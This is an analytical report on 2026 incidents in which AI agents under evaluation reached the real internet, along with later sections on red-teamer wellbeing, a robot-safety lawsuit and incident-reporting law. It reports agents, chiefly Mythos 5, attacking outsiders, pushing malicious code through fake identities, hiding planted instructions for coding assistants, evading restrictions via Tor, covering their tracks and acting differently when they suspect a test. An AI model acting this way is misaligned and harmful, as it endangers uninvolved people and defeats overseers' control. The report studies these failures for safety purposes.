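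The replays of Opus 4.7 suggest that false beliefs about a simulation were not the main problem. When researchers interrupted the run to ask, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to enter the company's system 75% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the site (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

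The operational explanation therefore fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, though in a different form from the one Anthropic gave in July. A clear scope would probably have protected the company, whatever the prompt said about the internet. The model was still reckless, because it assumed it had permission to attack a business it knew was real and almost never questioned that assumption.

Mythos 5's behaviour is much harder to excuse. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the run, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence only about 1% of the time. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%.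 But the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

Mythos 5 gave up its original route only when researchers added a clear statement that the system was live and on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays. A reminder of the scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Clearer instructions would have helped, but the model's tendency to continue what it had started could override them.

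The research model had been Anthropic's best evidence for optimism in July, since it was the newest of the three and had stopped unprompted. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in July was at least partly luck. If each group of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued much longer.

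The test's design also contributed to the same model's behavior. When researchers gave it a working way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times. Neither model would have needed to attack anyone to satisfy its instructions if they had allowed it to report that the test was broken.

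Anthropic compared models more directly by putting them in the same faulty situation, a simulated exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7, 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates differ too much for the test environment alone to explain the harm.

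These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary tests, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The exercise also simulated the internet, so a model that treated it as fake was right. The comparison between models is more informative than any single percentage, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking.

Some press coverage explains only how the models got online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* correctly stresses that this was not caused by "a model deciding to break out", but it doesn't explain why one of the models stopped and the others continued, or why Mythos 5 disregarded so much evidence.

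The September explanation is also somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic, which blames its own product in it. But both explanations come from the company. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has also set new requirements for outside evaluators.

Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, so the operational failure was a necessary cause. It was not sufficient, because most runs did no known harm and some models were far more likely than others to misbehave under the same conditions. Leaving the usual filters on would have stopped the first three incidents, but it would also have blocked the exercises almost as soon as they began.

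Mythos 5's failure stems partly from an earlier decision at Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without those exercises more useful, and it scored only slightly worse on safety tests, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a broader set of such exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

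## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its test machines internet access, whereas at Irregular nobody knew the machines had it. In July 2026, models in AISI's tests also used their access to target strangers. Most of the activity came from Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that had published malicious software during one of Irregular's exercises.

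AISI was comparing an established practice network with a new one. It left internet access on and switched the developers' filters off to give the models the means a capable human attacker would have. AISI describes both settings as common practice in the field. Internet access was standard in the institute's own hacking tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

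### What AISI told the agents

The instructions for this capture-the-flag exercise listed permitted and forbidden targets, but AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also had not told them not to deceive people. AISI intended the models to use the internet connection to download tools, and it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed explicit limits on other uses.

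A human security tester with these instructions would be very unlikely to treat a stranger's software project as a fair target. But in a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt incorrectly, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models toward improper methods, which fits OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same thing when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

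### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

These percentages are hard to generalise because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

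Ten runs in 122 is almost 2,000 times the rate that Anthropic found in its own records, where six runs in 141,006 caused harm. This is weak evidence about which organisation's tests were more dangerous, because all of AISI's runs had an open connection and used variants of one hard exercise, while Anthropic's covered many tasks and an unknown number took place in the faulty environment. AISI also counted attempts that failed.

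In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, but a maintainer must approve them. The agent submitted its change, researched the maintainers, and created several fake identities that it used to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people, and hid instructions where their AI coding assistants might read and follow them.

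The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

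### Three days of activity and an hour to stop it

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the run within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

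The hour measures only AISI's response time, and outsiders had been exposed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but its general security tools happened to detect the use of Tor. A less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. Even so, AISI reacted faster than the developers had. OpenAI let its test continue after an alert on 27 June, and Anthropic did not notice its January break-in for about seven months.

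AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted, who therefore learned about the test only after it had involved them. AISI also searched about 40,000 past transcripts, with close to four million messages, for earlier cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the attack

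On 23 October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. The two organisations had worked closely together and discussed their findings, so their conclusions are not fully independent. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for a separate review.

Like Anthropic in September, AISI relied mainly on replays. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They edited the summary, let the model continue for up to 50 turns and checked whether it kept attacking. Another AI model simulated the responses,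 and nothing reached the internet.

The original summary described real people as "personas", so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not make it attack less often. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be lower, but it is unlikely to be below about 86%. Yet with only about four clarifications, the model already answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person.

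The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 replays. A direct prohibition thus had a much larger effect than facts about the target, as in Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7. It might work even better in the operator's instructions, where such rules normally appear. But a failure rate near 12% would be far too high for evaluators to rely on a prohibition alone.

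The replays begin after the model has settled on its plan, so they measure how readily it gives the plan up. This may differ from how often it would adopt such a plan.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. In the main comparison of seven models, six frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

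One explanation is that the models rarely considered the question while working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. AISI suspects that alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but it doesn't know enough about the training to check.

When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid justification. In the most common type, which appeared in 90% of its answers, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many real programmers keep such files. In 17% of answers, the model argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of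 the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think training may have rewarded it, though their evidence for that is indirect. Their finding agrees with Anthropic's September account of biased reasoning in the same model. Both depend heavily on the text that models write while they work, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

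### How newer models behaved

AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
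|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

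The last column makes some of the low figures less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher with more room.

These rates do not predict what will happen in ordinary tests. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs but took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of the real ones. The simulations were probably harsher because every run began after repeated failure. The large differences between models under the same conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

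Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they suspect they are being tested. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training.

### Models that suspect a test

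Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often. More generally, the institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A system can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, just as a careful person might wonder whether an odd request was a test and then do the right thing for other reasons. To learn whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers need to vary how strongly the system suspects a test and keep the task the same.

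peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this on a small scale with a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. One added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. If the result holds up, a good score from the newer model may reveal little about its behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it involved cheating on one task, with no attacks on strangers.

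Anthropic's investigators also look for this effect using tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

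A test may underestimate the danger if the model suspects its conduct is being tested and holds back, or overestimate it if the model thinks its target is fake and attacks more freely than it would in real use. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

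### Whether realism justified the exposure

The argument for realistic tests is that underestimating a model can be dangerous. If a model fails a hacking challenge because it couldn't download a common tool, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and an attacker with an ordinary internet connection will get better results than the evaluators did. Cutting off the internet could lower a score much as a small computing budget does. However, AISI did not say in its August account how much the connection improved any model's score.

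AISI's experience gives little support to the argument that realism might also improve behaviour by giving a model less reason to think a website is fake. Mythos 5 called a GitHub maintainer simulated even though both the site and the maintainer were real. Models occasionally make this mistake in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed such suspicions in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are fake.

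Internet access can also make a capability score less accurate, because a model may find answers online, as Kimi K3 did. On 21 July, a week before the incident came to light, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

The opposing argument is that no gain in accuracy entitled AISI to place part of the test's risk on people who had not agreed to take part. A company that hires security testers knows about the attack and can call it off, but the maintainer on GitHub received no warning and had no such choice. The agent's false identities also made it harder for the maintainer to recognise what was happening.

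Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI did not intend the attack, but it had chosen to allow the internet access that made it possible. It had some reason to reconsider that choice, because OpenAI disclosed its own role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began targeting outsiders. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

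In AISI's defence, accurate tests may protect many more people than they endanger, and this test revealed a serious problem in Mythos 5 without causing any known damage. But the test did not need to put strangers at risk. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September test that also found attacks on outsiders but took place entirely in simulation. That test measured the model's conduct, not its hacking ability, so it does not prove that sealed tests can replace live ones for every purpose. Still, realism was a good reason to let the agent download tools but a poor reason to allow unrestricted contact, since an agent can download tools without being able to open accounts and write to strangers.

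AISI has since acted on much of this criticism. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, by 1 October, had made enough changes to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reviewed the design of the tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Its evaluators must now justify giving a model internet access, which they previously treated as the default.

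## Harm to the people who do the testing

The hacking tests of 2026 damaged computer systems, mostly other people's, and there is no sign that they injured any evaluators. Two other kinds of AI testing can hurt the tester directly. Red-teamers who look for violent or hateful output have to read it, and often have to write the request that produces it. People who test robots controlled by AI models may work close to machines strong enough to injure them.

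### What red-teamers read and write

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Microsoft Research, explains that the work can require red-teamers to play an adversary, such as a racist or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that person might use, and judge how harmful the model's answer is. Some tests use a harmless role instead, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

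The preparation can be unpleasant too. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red-teamer who had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there, and then worked through the material with colleagues.

Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from websites, read similar material. They often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. But moderators read what other people wrote, while a red-teamer helps create the material and succeeds by getting something worse out of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at this, the worse they could feel about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues connect such feelings with moral injury, which is distress caused by acting, or failing to act, in a way that violates one's own moral code.

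Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this active role makes red-teaming a distinct occupational hazard. They reasoned from other kinds of work and from experiments, and collected no new data. For example, they cite studies in which US veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced.

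They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The volunteers knew the learner wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text. This is a better comparison than war, because red-teamers don't hurt anyone either. But stress during an experiment is much less serious than a lasting illness.

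### How common the harm is

The proportion of red-teamers who develop a lasting mental health problem is unknown. Most of the direct evidence in both essays comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues and a newspaper article by two people who had done red-teaming. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote both essays and the Zhang study, so the three publications are not independent.

In mid-2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, guilt and hypervigilance (constantly watching for danger). On average, though, the people surveyed rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and said nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

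Only nine of the 67 participants did any red-teaming, and five of those nine also did other content work, so it is hard to tell which activity caused a symptom. The researchers recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and 78% of the sample were full-time employees. Freelance and volunteer red-teamers, who may have less support, could be worse off.

An experiment in South Korea measured distress before and after red-teaming. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice. One asked ChatGPT to play a job interviewer who mocks a candidate's dialect. The participants succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

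Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 86% of people like them would feel more distressed afterwards. Participants also believed less strongly that others valued their group, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of worrying reactions, which included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well.

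Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants reported a stronger sense of agency from protecting others. They took the second survey right after the task, before a breathing exercise and a debriefing, so it measured short-term distress. The study had no control group, and reading the same insults without having prompted them might have been just as upsetting. The choice of participants could bias the result in either direction, since the researchers looked for people the prejudice had already hurt but excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma.

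Researchers know more about content moderators than about red-teamers, but estimates of PTSD among moderators still vary widely with the method. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave a questionnaire to 166 moderators abroad and 19 in the United States. In both groups, about 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD. Five of the 19 moderators in the United States scored that high, but trained interviewers who assessed the same 19 found PTSD in only one. A rate for red-teamers based only on questionnaires could therefore be several times too high.

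The interviews still found signs of harm. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 data labellers and technical support workers. The study did not assess anyone before they started the job, so it can't show that moderation caused the disorders.

It is also unclear how much the hours of exposure matter. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between daily hours of distressing content and symptoms, whereas people with longer exposure in the survey by Zhang and colleagues slept worse. Shift length may explain the difference. Gauthier's moderators typically spent four hours a day or less on such content, while 45% of Zhang's sample worked with it for more than four hours at a stretch. Red-teamers in Zhang's survey worked with it for a median of an hour and a half at a stretch, so shorter sessions might help them less than they would help moderators.

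In one respect, red-teaming fits the claim about testers better than the hacking incidents do. Red-teamers look for a model's worst output so that developers can keep it from the public, and if this works, they see far more of it than most users will. But none of these studies compares red-teamers' mental health with users'.

### Which exposure can be removed

Automation can spare people from inventing abusive requests, since one model can write the attacks and another can sort the answers. Even a prepared list of prompts may help. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have come up with the prompts. But a person still has to read any answers the software cannot sort.

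Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 15 red-teamers in China. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The tools have probably improved since then.

Automation might reduce the total hours of exposure while making each hour worse. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), people who label data already get more of the complex and sensitive material as software takes over the routine tasks. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation would also draw money away from support for the people who still do the work.

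Some of those people will be hard to replace. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Developers need the judgement of people in such groups to find subtle prejudice, but the Korean experiment suggests that these people may find the work especially upsetting.

Filters can make images and video easier to bear by blurring them, hiding faces or removing sound. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who worked with harmful content for longer stretches found blurring and face-blocking more useful, but one participant needed to see images unfiltered to understand the context. Text is harder to filter, because nobody can judge a threat without reading it. Eight of the nine red-teamers worked with text.

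Employers can try to limit the effect on people who have to read the material. Pendse and colleagues borrow several methods from other professions. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and red-teamers could do something similar by keeping a separate username or chat application for their adversarial work. They could vary their caseload, as social workers do. They could also talk with colleagues about how the work felt, and hear which safety improvements it led to. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that writing about an adversary in the third person, instead of speaking as one, may give red-teamers some psychological distance.

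These proposals are plausible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test theirs on red-teamers. The closest evidence they cite is a study of moderators. Those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. People who feel worse are more likely to seek help, so this doesn't mean the services failed.

Gillespie and colleagues list simpler measures, such as content warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. They point out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers choose to offer. Employers may hesitate to measure distress, since finding it could increase their legal liability. Confidentiality agreements can also stop workers from speaking publicly.

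Testers may be unwell even when few of them use the support available. The organisers of a public red-teaming event in 2023 considered the event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues object that stigma or lack of awareness can also keep people away. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

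### The Figure AI lawsuit

Companies that build humanoid robots increasingly control them with learned models, and their staff have to work near the prototypes. In one dispute over the danger this poses, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports Gruendel's claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also accuses Figure of dismissing several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that he says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer in September that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

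According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the complaint alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 robot produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. AIgazine, a less established outlet, also reports an allegation that early prototypes moved erratically around employees and nearly struck one in the head.

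Figure denied the allegations, telling CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. These accounts date from the first days of the case, before any court had tested the evidence. The claim about force should be easier to check than the others, because impact tests produce measurements. Even if all of Gruendel's allegations are true, they describe a serious hazard and a near miss rather than an injury.

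The injury records for industrial robots end in 2022 at the latest, before most humanoid robots existed, so they can't show how often tests of humanoids hurt people.

### Why learned movements are harder to predict

A conventional industrial robot follows a programmed path. It may still restart unexpectedly, but engineers know where the arm will go and can put a fence around it.

A learned controller is a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands many times a second. Developers train it on examples or through trial and error rather than specifying each movement in advance. If the light changes or a cup is slightly farther away, the robot may move differently. In a situation unlike its training, it may make a movement that no tester has seen.

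Repeated tests help less than one might expect. If a robot hands over a cup 100 times without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate applies only to similar conditions, so it is little help in predicting what happens when the cup slips. Retraining the robot's network can also change how it behaves in tasks it had already performed safely.

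Stopping the robot can be dangerous too. A fixed arm can hold its position with brakes, but a robot on two legs may fall over when it loses power, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The area it can reach also moves as it walks, so a fence protects people only if it keeps them out of everywhere the robot can walk.

Developers can limit speed and force with controls that don't depend on the network. Limiting force involves a trade-off, because a robot that carries heavy objects needs enough strength to hurt someone.

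Much of the exposure is avoidable. Engineers can try new software in simulation, operate the prototype from another room and measure collisions with an instrumented dummy. Someone still has to free a trapped hand or replace a joint, but they can often do it with the power locked off.

Developers eventually have to test a home robot beside a person, because a dummy doesn't step backwards or reach for the same cup. They can leave these tests until the robot has passed all the others, and begin at a speed and force too low to cause serious injury.

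## Laws and reporting duties while a system is being tested

Researchers can study severe robot injuries in the United States partly because a federal rule, 29 CFR 1904.39, requires employers to report them. Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the resulting accounts for robot accidents. The rule applies whatever the machine was doing at the time, so if a robot kills a technician during a trial run, the employer must report the death just as it would during production. Most laws on AI incidents treat tests differently, and some exclude them.

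### Injuries at work

*Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an employer to tell OSHA about a worker's death within eight hours and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. If the employer learns of the injury late, the time runs from when it finds out.

The rule requires employers to report a death only if it happens within 30 days of the accident, and the other injuries only if they happen within 24 hours. Employers need not report near misses, hospital stays for observation alone, or most accidents on public roads. A worker whose ribs are broken by a robot may not appear in the reports if no hospital admits them, and a red-teamer who becomes depressed after months of reading abusive text would not appear either.

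Older records have a larger gap because employers previously had to report only deaths and accidents that put three or more workers in hospital, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. An accident in which a robot crushed one person's hand would usually have gone unreported. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2018), employers with ten or fewer staff are also partly exempt from keeping injury records, though they still have to report severe cases.

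The rule covers injuries during tests, but the employer need only give a "brief description" of what happened, without stating whether the machine was new, under repair or being tested. This is one reason the robot data are hard to sort.

### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. According to the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the first exemption covers work on commercial products as well as pure science.

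The first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, warns that developers could exploit the unclear boundary between simulated and real-world testing, for instance by adding live data to a simulation. Irregular's faulty exercises mixed the two by accident. But the Act's definition concerns planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it does not fit the case of an agent escaping from a sandbox well.

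Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act's scientific exemption is narrow. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which has a similar exemption for experiments under "controlled conditions". Under official guidance on that law, the phrase means that researchers have procedures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. By that standard, a hacking test with an unnoticed route to the internet would have trouble qualifying. Pistillo admits that the comparison is uncertain, partly because EU data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly.

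He also argues that the Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally. This could matter for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. But under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, so use by staff in California might not count.

### The five-day duty in the EU's code

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined. Following the code helps a developer show compliance with the Act but does not prove it.

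A developer that has signed must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

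Two parts of the code suggest that it covers tests. The reporting duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which elsewhere in the code includes development before release. The code's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards, the kind that evaluators use to measure hacking ability. But a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act, so these passages help only where the Act already applies.

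The Hugging Face intrusion involved two models in different legal positions. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so if OpenAI was offering it in the EU by then, the company would have difficulty invoking the exemption for testing before release. The research model was not on the market. By METR's estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 35 of the agents in the attack. That may be enough to create a duty to report, but a regulator who could consider only those 35 agents would miss most of the attack.

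### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission is now testing how far the Act reaches. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed in October 2026 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office's first requests covered, among other topics, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

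Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent is put into service when it escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied, in effect, that the AI Office would leave tests alone unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

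Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, at least for the research model. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, because an escaped model harms its victim just as much if the developer was still testing it. The Commission could also avoid the wording problem by arguing that a developer with models already on the EU market must manage those models' risks throughout development, and that a badly contained test breaches that duty.

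Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

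The duties on developers began in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents about three weeks earlier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models before release. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

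The law covers unreleased models but defines incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. Two are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stolen credentials and copied code at Hugging Face fall far short of that threshold.

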